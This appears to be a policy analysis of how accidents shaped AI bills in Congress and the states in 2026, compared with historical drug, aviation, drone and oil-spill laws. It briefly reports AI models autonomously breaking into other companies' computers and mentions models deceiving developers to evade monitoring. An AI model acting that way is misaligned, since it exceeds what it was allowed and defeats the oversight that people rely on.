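A company would have little protection in the first weeks. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order. The Secretary would choose who ran the hearing. After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. Supporters can argue that a power meant for imminent disasters would be useless if a lawsuit could suspend it, and that the short time limits make up for the weak review.

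This power is closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft after a danger appears than to premarket approval, since a company could release a model without asking anyone. Its usefulness would depend on whether the government learned of the danger in time. The July bill therefore required a licensed organization to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The June draft included a similar duty but allowed seven days and named the attorney general as the recipient.

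The break-ins in July might not have met the test for halting a model. The Secretary would have had to find a present or impending risk that the models would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack by a model acting alone could qualify, but only if harm on that scale was foreseeable. So the government could have learned of an accident like this one within three days without having the power to halt the model.

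Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other attempt. An official could still restrict a model on other grounds, but the company might then argue that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

### Did the incident cause the changes?

The suspension power was very probably planned before the second disclosure. The file name of the bill's summary is dated July 21, the day of that disclosure, and the summary already describes the two kinds of order, the hearing, the court review and the $10 million fine. The bill's text is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on July 22. It is very unlikely that anyone designed so detailed a procedure, had lawyers draft it and wrote a summary in a few hours.

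The first disclosure came on July 16, five days before the date on the summary. A small team could have drafted the section in that time, especially if it adapted an existing emergency law. Members of Congress might also have heard about the incident privately. The dates alone don't rule out either possibility.

The bill's numbering suggests that an earlier version had lettered definitions. The definitions in section 2 are numbered 1 to 22, but other sections refer to them by letter, such as "subsection (l)" for the computing threshold and "subsection (o)" for large developers. The letters match the numbered list only if "imminent catastrophic risk" was already item (m). So the earlier version contained the term on which the suspension power depends. This makes a last-minute insertion less likely, though it does not show when the earlier version was written or whether it contained the power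 itself.

Several events before July could have prompted the new section. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had already drawn attention in Washington between April and June. The July bill also added cyber weapons to the list of dangers, which could reflect concern about those models as easily as concern about the OpenAI break-ins. The sponsors may also have been responding to criticism of the June draft, which they had published for comment and a safety group had called too weak. The limit on the president's powers suggests that someone also worried about improvised government action against a model, which an accident at a company does not explain.

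Some changes that look like responses to the accident come from state laws. The new category of incident, a model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring, closely follows wording in California's SB 53, which became law in 2025. The 72-hour deadline and the phrase describing when it starts resemble those in New York's RAISE Act. Since the July bill was meant to replace these laws, its drafters had good reason to copy them.

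The incident may still have affected when the bill came out, but late July is also the last chance to introduce a bill before the long August recess, which is enough to explain the date. Most likely, the sponsors had written most of the July bill before they knew about the break-ins, and the news gave them a better argument for it.

The clearest effect on the text came a month later. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on August 24 that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill because of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. He also wanted a committee to mark up the bill in September. His request suggests that the July bill did not fully address the incident.

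### Bills written after the incident

Other members wrote new bills instead of amending the House one, including the AI Kill Switch Act and a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, offered a version that would leave control of the switch with the companies. He asked for a Senate vote on it in September, but it did not become law.

Who controls a switch for stopping an AI model matters more than whether one exists. A company knows its own systems and can stop a model faster than an official who must first gather evidence. But the company loses money and time when it stops a model, and it may not notice the problem. FRONTIER gave the decision to the Commerce Secretary, which avoids the conflict of interest but adds delay.

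Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A November article in *Reason* argued that it would criminalize AI systems already in use. That month Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

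By then, Congress had dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Having many proposals can make a policy window harder to use, since supporters of action may split among rival bills. On September 15, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had not reached a consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

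Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, held talks on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chair, and John Thune, the majority leader, who controlled the Senate's floor time. Thune and Klobuchar had sponsored an AI accountability bill together in 2023. The three were the senators best placed to move a bill through the Senate, but their talks had not produced a law by early December.

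After the July disclosures, Congress had less than six months left to pass AI bills, with a recess and an election in between. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged on September 16 that the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying. The same day McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do it quickly. The FRONTIER Act had been introduced only a week after the incident, whereas S. 5 had already passed the Senate when the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths became public.

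### The position in December 2026

The proposals became stricter in the fall. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three main bills on frontier AI as of December 4. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who evaluates the models | What the government could do |
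|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit the pace of development |

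The MONITOR Act would introduce premarket approval for AI, which neither the June draft nor the July bill had proposed. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. In practice, the Center could ban fully automated AI research. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, which is directly relevant to a break-in like the one in July.

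Its main weakness is that most measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The June draft, despite its gaps, had a one-year deadline for frameworks and audits.

The treatment of state laws changed most. The June draft and the July bill would both have preempted some of them, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. A similar concession on self-driving cars might have won over several senators in January 2018. The December sponsors made theirs before any committee forced them to, which suggests that the politics had shifted against preemption.

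The July incident probably contributed to this shift, but so did other things. Democrats won control of Congress in November and will be better able to pass strict bills from January. Public alarm about AI had also grown for reasons unrelated to the break-ins. The December texts appeared more than four months after the incident, too late to attribute any particular clause to it based on timing alone.

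The stronger bills did not gain broader support. Obernolte, who sponsored the July bill, has not formally signed on to Trahan's revised version, although Trahan has said that the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. The June draft and the July bill were weaker, but a Republican led each of them while Republicans controlled the House.

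The executive branch has meanwhile acted on one subject of the bills. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. As with NHTSA's crash-reporting order, companies may have to act before a federal statute requires them to, but a later administration could drop the requirement.

As of early December 2026, none of these bills had become law. H.R. 9925, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and every other pending AI bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Discussion drafts such as the SAFE AI Act cannot lapse because they were never introduced, but their sponsors would have to introduce them in the new Congress. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the incoming majority's interest in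 the subject. Members of that majority can reuse any of the 2026 texts, the most recent of which are the three from December.

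## State AI laws, 2024 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI before the OpenAI break-ins became public in July 2026. The California laws grew out of a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The California legislature was also considering a bill on outside verification when the news came, so the bill's text from before and after can be compared.

### SB 1047 and the veto

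California's legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047 by a wide margin in 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that it would have made companies liable for harms caused by their AI models. It would also have required a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down if someone misused it or it went out of control. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state laws by the think tank CSIS, notes that the bill would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that supplied the computing power.

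Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. According to Legal Dive, he accepted that California might need its own rules but wrote that they "must be based on empirical evidence and science." He then commissioned a report from AI experts, who published it in June 2025. Its recommendations included outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers.

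### SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, wrote SB 53 in response to that report. The new bill had no shutdown requirement. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework for their frontier models and follow it. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The bill was strongest in July 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which traced how lawmakers weakened it over the next two months:

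- *Fines.* The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- *Audits.* The July text required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The final law only makes them disclose whether they used outside evaluators.
- *Hacking.* Companies would have had to report theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, whenever this could create a safety risk. After September 5 they had to report it only if someone was injured or killed.
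- *Whistleblowers.* Protection shrank to employees in critical safety roles and no longer covered contractors.

Lawmakers broadened the bill in one respect, lowering its threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or injuries to 50 after Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned the figure in a hearing.

No accident prompted SB 53 or the changes made to it. Wiener's office said the changes came from talks among the governor's staff, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but could not say who had asked for which edit. Wiener defended the bill partly as a way to avoid a later overreaction, telling a Republican senator that if the state did nothing and "something goes badly awry", the response could stifle innovation. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

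The bargaining left a gap in incident reporting that mattered when the OpenAI break-ins became public. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, or if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. In California, a developer would therefore probably not have to report that its model had broken into another company's computers without injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

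### The chatbot bills of 2025

While Wiener was negotiating SB 53, the legislature was considering two bills on companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations with their users. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, mainly required disclosures and safety procedures. Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill (AB) 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or having sexually explicit conversations.

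On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old, sued OpenAI over his suicide, which he had discussed with ChatGPT. The lawsuit drew national attention and came less than three weeks before the legislature finished for the year. In October 2024, before Padilla introduced SB 243, a Florida mother had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide.

Earlier versions of both bills required regular independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis that reviews California's attempts to require AI audits. Neither final version did, and the lawsuit did not bring the requirement back. AB 1064's audit clause was in only the third text of the bill, so lawmakers may have cut it well before August. It is less clear when lawmakers cut SB 243's clause.

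| Subject | Earlier versions | Final versions, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits in SB 243 | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Audits in AB 1064 | Regular, with full access to documents | None |
| Suicide protocol in SB 243 | Required | Required |
| Limits on chatbots for children in AB 1064 | Strict | Strict |

SB 243 had for months included the clause most relevant to the Raine case, which requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The final bill also required companies to remind users they knew were minors every three hours that they were talking to a machine, and let people sue over violations. Mithani (2025) reports in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* that Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups withdrew their support as lawmakers weakened SB 243, and backed AB 1064 instead.

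Both bills passed, and on October 13 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. He warned in his veto message that AB 1064 could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). The technology industry had similarly argued that the bill would take away useful tools such as AI tutors. Newsom called SB 243 the better way to protect children. The head of Common Sense Media called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", while OpenAI praised it (WIND, *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*).

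The lawsuit may have helped both bills through the legislature, but the milder one let Newsom act on the problem while rejecting the stricter one. Comparing versions of a single bill would miss this disadvantage of having a weak draft ready.

The weak version settled the matter only briefly. By July 2026 the California legislature was considering two new chatbot bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, that would require annual independent audits. On September 10 Governor Newsom signed a package of child-protection laws covering social media and AI chatbots, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

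### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. But Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it ten days before the OpenAI incident became public.

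| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | None | None | None |
| Independent audits | Required | Optional | Optional | Required every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |

All three enacted laws require companies to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. They define frontier models the same way and apply their main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

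New York gave up several stronger provisions to reach this common position. Its 2025 bill originally required audits, protected whistleblowers and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses. The final law omitted the audits and whistleblower protections and capped repeat fines at $3 million. However, New York adopted some stricter language from California, lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or injuries to 50 and including the risk of losing control of a model. It also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

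Illinois went further than either state by requiring annual audits in SB 315. The auditors must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, and the attorney general can see their reports. Companies must publish a summary of the findings. Unlike the federal draft of June 2026, SB 315 did not create a licensing system for auditors.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, the strongest of the three state laws, less than a year after audits were dropped from SB 53. The politics had therefore changed before the OpenAI break-ins in July, which did not contribute to the Illinois law. One possible reason for the change is Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had alarmed officials in April.

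### SB 813 before and after the incident

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapists' patient records. A month later McNerney replaced its text with a plan for private organizations to certify AI models, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Developers of certified models would have gained a defense against lawsuits over injuries. McNerney weakened that defense in the spring of 2025 and dropped it in January 2026.

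In June 2026, McNerney and Bauer-Kahan announced that they would make SB 813 work together with Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which would create a registry of AI auditors (MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026)). Business groups had opposed AB 1405 partly because, they said, AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no professional standards. To address this, SB 813 would supply standards and identify the most capable auditors as independent verification organizations.

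The pre-accident draft is the July 2 text, which included the changes the Assembly committee approved on July 1. The next table compares it with the signed law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces.

| Subject | July 2 draft | Law signed September 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the system | A new seven-member commission, set up by July 2027 | The existing Government Operations Agency, with rules due by January 2028 | Commission dropped |
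| State standards for AI systems | A minimum tier and an advanced tier | None | Dropped |
| What verifiers must be able to do | Judge whether a system's risk is acceptable and will stay so | Assess risks and identify ways to measure them | Carried over, weakened |
| Verifiers' independence | Must manage conflicts of interest | The same, and their pay cannot depend on their findings | Carried over, made stronger |
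| Annual reports by verifiers | Not required | Required | Added |
| Lapses in a verifier's cybersecurity | Not listed as grounds for suspension | Listed | Added |
| Developers' duty to hire a verifier | None | None, stated explicitly | Carried over |
| Ability to shut down a model | Not required | Not required | No change |

The signed law was weaker than the draft in the most important respects. Under it, the state decides who is qualified to assess an AI system but no longer decides how safe the system should be. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes the verifiers as bodies that will assess new frontier models, but they will do so only if a developer chooses to hire them, because section 8898.4 rules out any duty to use one.

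The commission was removed from the bill on August 24, more than a month after the incident became public, but the reasons for removing it seem to predate the news. The committee's July 1 analysis had already suggested fitting the commission more fully into an existing agency. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for every use of AI. Cost may also have been a factor, since the bill spent a week in August on the Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where expensive bills wait for a decision. Earlier in 2026, Virginia's legislature had reduced a similar plan for licensing verifiers to a study.

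Two additions could be responses to the break-ins, though neither is clearly linked to them. One is the cybersecurity clause, but it concerns the verifiers' own security and would be sensible in any case. The other requires the agency to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups.

The incident may have made the bill easier to pass. The Senate approved an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 in January and the final one by 39 to 0 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). But the final version also required much less of the industry, which could equally explain the lack of opposition. Assembly committee votes were 11 to 2 before the incident and 11 to 3 after it, when the bill still included the commission. On August 25, the day after the commission was removed, the software industry group BSA still objected that the state should first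 decide whether independent verification was needed.

Lawmakers did not remove a kill switch from SB 813 or AB 1405, although news coverage of the signing, which noted that neither bill had one, could give that impression. The digests of SB 813's versions contain no shutdown requirement. The closest provision, in the 2025 text, required a certifying organization to withdraw its certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements, but this would not have stopped the developer from running the model. The kill switch was in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years before the signing.

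AB 1405 requires the state to set up its registry by January 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Newsom signed it together with SB 813. In a statement that day, McNerney cited news from "just this week" about the dangers of AI. He probably meant the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction, rather than the July break-ins.

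### Newsom's September order

The clearest response to the incidents came nine days after Newsom signed the two bills. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports. He asked for proposals on:

- a kill switch;
- outside evaluation of AI models;
- independent checks on the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires;
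- reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like the recent ones.

California had already considered and given up a version of each item. The kill switch came from SB 1047, and SB 53 had included the audits until September 2025. The request on incident reports would cover break-ins that hurt nobody, which SB 53 left out. CSIS, whose analysis ran through June 2026, had concluded that the kill switch had lost support, and none of the newer state bills it examined included one.

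Newsom's order was a response to the July break-ins, incidents involving Anthropic's models, Coxon's warning and a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. The order created no new duties for developers. It asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, CBS News reported. Newsom had also raised the possibility of a special legislative session, which would let lawmakers act before the next regular one.

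### Lock-in or a floor

These laws can be read as a compromise made in Sacramento in 2025 that spread before anyone had tested it. New York gave up audits and large fines as it moved closer to SB 53, and the federal draft of June 2026 copied some of SB 53's provisions almost word for word. Each state that adopts the same language gives companies another reason to resist changing it, since they can argue that different rules would be costly to follow. CSIS describes the measures most of these laws share as the minimum everyone involved could accept.

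SB 53 can instead be read as a minimum that later laws can build on. Illinois kept the framework and added audits, and New York kept its faster reporting deadline. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, 2025). With a common text already in place, legislators can work on what is missing instead of arguing again about which companies to cover.

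The laws can have similar wording without one state having copied another, because many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in drafting them, and legislators from different states coordinated their work. CSIS therefore describes the laws as having evolved together. If companies would have accepted only a certain level of regulation in any state, New York might have passed a similar law even if California had never passed one.

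The record so far supports the floor reading for Illinois, which added duties without an accident prompting it. It is less encouraging for California. Eight weeks after the incident became public, the state had a system for approving verifiers, but it still did not require frontier developers to hire them and had not closed the gap in SB 53's reporting rule. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year by early December 2026, so it is too soon to call these weaknesses lock-in. A federal law that adopted the states' text and barred them from going further would make lock-in much more likely, because Illinois could no longer add what California had left out.

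## What decided the fate of each draft

The table compares eleven measures that had a text, or at least a published plan, before an accident. California's AI laws are the most recent. Three of the eleven were already law when the accident happened. For those, the second column gives how long the law had been in force, and the later columns show what legislators did to it afterward. The table omits the ROTOR Act because its sponsors wrote it after the Washington collision.

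| Measure | Pending before the accident | Accident to law | Carried over | Added | Dropped | Weakness left | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 | 4 years 4 months | 8 months | Ban on dangerous drugs | Safety review of new drugs | FDA control of advertising | No proof that drugs work | 1962 |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | 15 months | 3 months | Proof that drugs work | Tighter rules on drug trials | Compulsory licensing, before the news | Salespeople's claims to doctors | Still open in 1974 |
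| US aviation law, 1958 | 11 months, as a plan | 4 months | One agency for all air traffic | Military exception | Agency control of accident investigations | Old rules on routes and fares | 1978 |
| US aircraft certification, 2018 | In force 24 days | 26 months, to the 2020 Act | Delegation to manufacturers | Duty to disclose automatic systems | Duty to delegate critical features | Broad duty to delegate | 2020, in part |
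| US model aircraft rule, 2012 | In force 5 years 7 months | 12 months, to the 2018 repeal | Duty to give way to manned aircraft | Registration and a knowledge test | Ban on FAA rules | The ban itself | 2018 |
| AV START, 2017–18 | 6 months | No law | Preemption and exemptions | Protection for state traffic laws | Nothing central | Preemption with no end date | Never enacted |
| British drone law, 2021 | 13 months, as proposals | 12 weeks for an order, 28 months for the Act | Police powers, narrowed | Stop and search | Duty to use safety apps | Small no-fly zone at airports | 2019 |
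| California SB 243, 2025 | Under a year | 7 weeks | Suicide protocol | Nothing clearly linked | Audits, perhaps earlier | No audits | More chatbot rules in 2026 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | In force 6 months | No amendment yet | All of it | Nothing | Nothing | Break-ins without injury go unreported | Not yet |
| California SB 813, 2026 | 16 months | 8 weeks | State approval of verifiers | Verifiers' annual reports | State standards for AI systems | No duty to hire a verifier | Not yet |
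| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | 6 weeks, as a draft | No law yet | Safety frameworks | Power to suspend a model | Whistleblower protection | Preemption with no end date | Changed in the December draft |

A long wait did not make a bill pass faster once the accident came. The 1938 drug bill had been before Congress for more than four years and still took eight months to pass after the accident, while the 1962 bill had waited 15 months and took three. Bills usually wait for years because of a dispute, and an accident does not necessarily end it.

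### Tightening and loosening

All three measures that loosened the rules ended badly for their supporters, but an accident clearly did the damage in only one case. This weakens the simplest explanation of these results, that an accident helps a bill that tightens the rules and hurts one that loosens them. The clear case is the duty to delegate certification work, which Congress cut back after the 737 MAX crashes. AV START died, but five senators had objected to it before Elaine Herzberg's death. Congress repealed the ban on model aircraft rules after a court used it to strike down drone registration, and the only collision involved just dented a helicopter's rotor blade.

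The other eight measures, which tightened the rules, are more mixed. The two drug laws gained strict new clauses. The British Act gained a stop-and-search power, but ministers narrowed some of its other police powers. SB 813 fits worst, because California legislators removed its standard-setting commission after the OpenAI break-ins became public and then passed the bill.

An accident seems to make a bill that tightens regulation more likely to pass, but it less reliably makes the bill stricter. Legislators want to vote for something on the subject, and opponents who can no longer stop a bill can still bargain over its text. The severity of the harm may explain part of the difference between cases, since the elixir and thalidomide killed or disabled children and the break-ins injured nobody. But nobody was injured at Gatwick either, and British ministers enlarged the no-fly zone within 12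 weeks.

### Additions that fit the accident

Two additions closely fit a common complaint about hasty laws, that legislators write rules for the last accident. The 1938 review of new drugs would have stopped Massengill, and the 2020 duty to disclose software that acts without a pilot's command fits MCAS almost exactly. In both cases the cause was known before Congress acted.

Legislation matched the accident less closely where legislators did not know the cause or had no time to study it. Nobody ever identified the drone at Gatwick, and the larger restricted zone mainly addressed a complaint that airlines had made months earlier. The power to suspend an AI model appeared a week after the OpenAI break-ins, but its drafters had very probably written it already, and it might not have covered those break-ins. The plan for the 1958 aviation agency also predated the two collisions that led to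 its creation.

The 1962 amendments fall in between. Congress tightened the rules on drug trials, which was the right subject, but the new animal tests would not have reliably caught thalidomide's dangers.

### Disputed aims

A third explanation is that a disputed aim drops out if it has nothing to do with the accident. But two such aims were already failing before the accidents. The Senate committee had removed compulsory licensing, part of Kefauver's attack on drug patents, before the public heard of thalidomide. FDA control of advertising was losing in the House before anyone drank the elixir. The accidents did not help the sponsors get these clauses back.

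Whether a clause was disputed mattered more than whether it was relevant to the accident. The 1962 rule that drugs must work had no connection to thalidomide, but it survived because few people were still fighting it. State standards for AI systems had a fairly direct connection to the July break-ins, and California dropped them. The apple growers' special court procedure of 1938 was an exception. It was disputed and had no connection to the poisoning, yet a version of it became law because the growers had allies in the House.

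An accident can still rescue a disputed clause, as Gatwick did for the unpopular British stop-and-search power.

### Regulators that acted first

Agencies usually responded to these accidents before legislatures did. FDA inspectors recovered the elixir under the 1906 Act, the Civil Aeronautics Board put more flights under controllers' direction in 1958, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

This did not stop Congress from legislating after all three, though it could reasonably be expected to reduce the pressure for a new law. The FDA's seizures may even have helped the 1938 bill, because the agency could complain about how little legal basis it had for them. Britain fits the expectation better, since its Act came more than two years after the order that widened the no-fly zone, but an election and the pandemic explain much of that delay.

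Self-driving cars best fit the idea that a bill is less likely to pass when regulators can already act. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021, California suspended Cruise's permits under its own rules, and Congress still has not passed a statute on the subject. But Congress had already failed to pass AV START before NHTSA issued its order. A lack of regulatory power does not guarantee a new law either. No federal agency had clear authority to halt an AI model when the July break-ins became public, and Congress had not granted it by early December.

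### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

These explanations come from the eleven cases, so they were bound to fit them to some degree. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is a separate test. Congress had been working on it since 1975, originally to ensure that people harmed by an oil spill received compensation. The company responsible would pay up to a limit, and a fund financed by a fee on oil would cover the rest.

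Jones (1989), *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, describes how oil spill liability legislation failed in seven Congresses in a row. The House passed a version in five of them, and the Senate passed one twice. Jones writes that the main obstacle was preemption. The House wanted one national system to replace state cleanup funds and liability laws, and the Senate resisted. His account favors the House's side, since Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat, chaired the House committee in charge of the bill and was one of its first sponsors.

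By the late 1980s the two sides had moved somewhat closer. In 1986 Jones's committee agreed to let states keep their own funds. The same year Congress enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for the federal fund. The tax would begin only if Congress passed the rest of the system by a deadline, which it later extended to the end of 1990.

Jones introduced a new bill, H.R. 1465, on March 16, 1989, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by NOAA, the US ocean agency. Eight days later the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil.

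#### What the spill settled

The spill did not immediately end the dispute over preemption. Three months later, on June 21, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 to preempt state liability laws and to bar states from taxing oil to pay for damage that the federal fund would cover. Over the next three days, vessels spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston.

In November the full House voted to let states keep stricter laws. That question took up most of a day-long debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws*. The House then passed the bill by 375 votes to 5. The final Act, as reproduced by Justia, lets states impose "any additional liability or requirements" for oil pollution within their borders.

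Negotiators from the two chambers did not meet until April 1990. Birkland expects delay after an accident to help opponents, and oil lobbyists expected the same. But Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (1990) reported that the delay had only allowed time for more tanker accidents. In June the Mega Borg spilled 5.1 million gallons off Texas. The negotiators agreed in July, both chambers approved the bill unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on August 18, almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill.

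Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous vote to public concern about the Exxon Valdez and three spills in a single 24-hour period. Birkland credits outrage at the visible damage in Alaska with ending the 14-year deadlock.

Politics had changed too. George Mitchell of Maine, who had sponsored the Senate's 1986 bill without preemption, became majority leader two months before the spill. The tax deadline also gave supporters a reason to finish in 1990. These changes might have produced a law eventually, but the bill had failed so often that the spill was probably the main reason it passed when it did.

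#### What the spill added

The official title of U.S. Congress' *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (1990) mentions only limits on liability and a compensation fund, followed by "and for other purposes." These purposes grew a great deal after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the final Act combined numerous bills in nine titles. It required companies to take steps to prevent spills and write detailed plans for containing them, according to Salon's *Gulf spill raises questions about Exxon Valdez law* (2010), and it required new tankers to have double hulls. It also introduced drug and alcohol testing for some ship workers, according to Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990), after reports that the Exxon Valdez's captain had been drinking.

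This supports two of the explanations fairly well. The parts of the bill that tightened the rules were strengthened, with additions that addressed the accident's apparent causes and the poor response to it. The preemption clause, which would have loosened companies' obligations in strict states, was dropped.

Preemption fits less well with the idea that only aims irrelevant to the accident were dropped. In the November debate, its supporters argued that a single federal standard would produce a faster response to the next Exxon Valdez, but they still lost.

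Existing powers did not reduce the need for a law. The main federal cleanup fund held $7.3 million in June 1989, by which time Exxon had already spent more than $200 million. A separate fund for oil from the Alaska pipeline held nearly $250 million but could pay no more than $100 million per accident, and Exxon had not requested money from it.

The Act had its own weaknesses. According to Environment Hawai'i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*, no ship was likely to sail with an approved response plan before August 1993, more than four years after the spill, because the Act set so many successive deadlines for the Coast Guard and the industry.

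An older weakness, the low cap on offshore oil platforms' liability, lasted longer. The Act limited a platform's liability for damages to $75 million, on top of cleanup costs. Jones's committee had used the same figure for facilities in its 1987 bill, and the cap was still in place when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. This looks like lock-in, since the 1989 accident involved a tanker and gave legislators little reason to reconsider the cap for platforms.

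### Old ideas in crisis laws

After accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which imposed new duties on public companies and their auditors. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argues that much of the act came from proposals that reformers had promoted for years and that had little to do with why Enron failed.

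Romano, a Yale law professor, examined four provisions, traced their history, and compared them with published research. One required a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to consist entirely of independent members. Romano found 16 studies of such committees:

- Ten found that full independence did not improve a company's performance or the honesty of its accounts.
- One gave inconsistent results.
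- Five found an improvement, but Romano considers three of those unreliable because of flaws in their methods.

A few studies suggested that financial expertise mattered more than complete independence, but the Act required companies only to disclose whether their committees had an expert.

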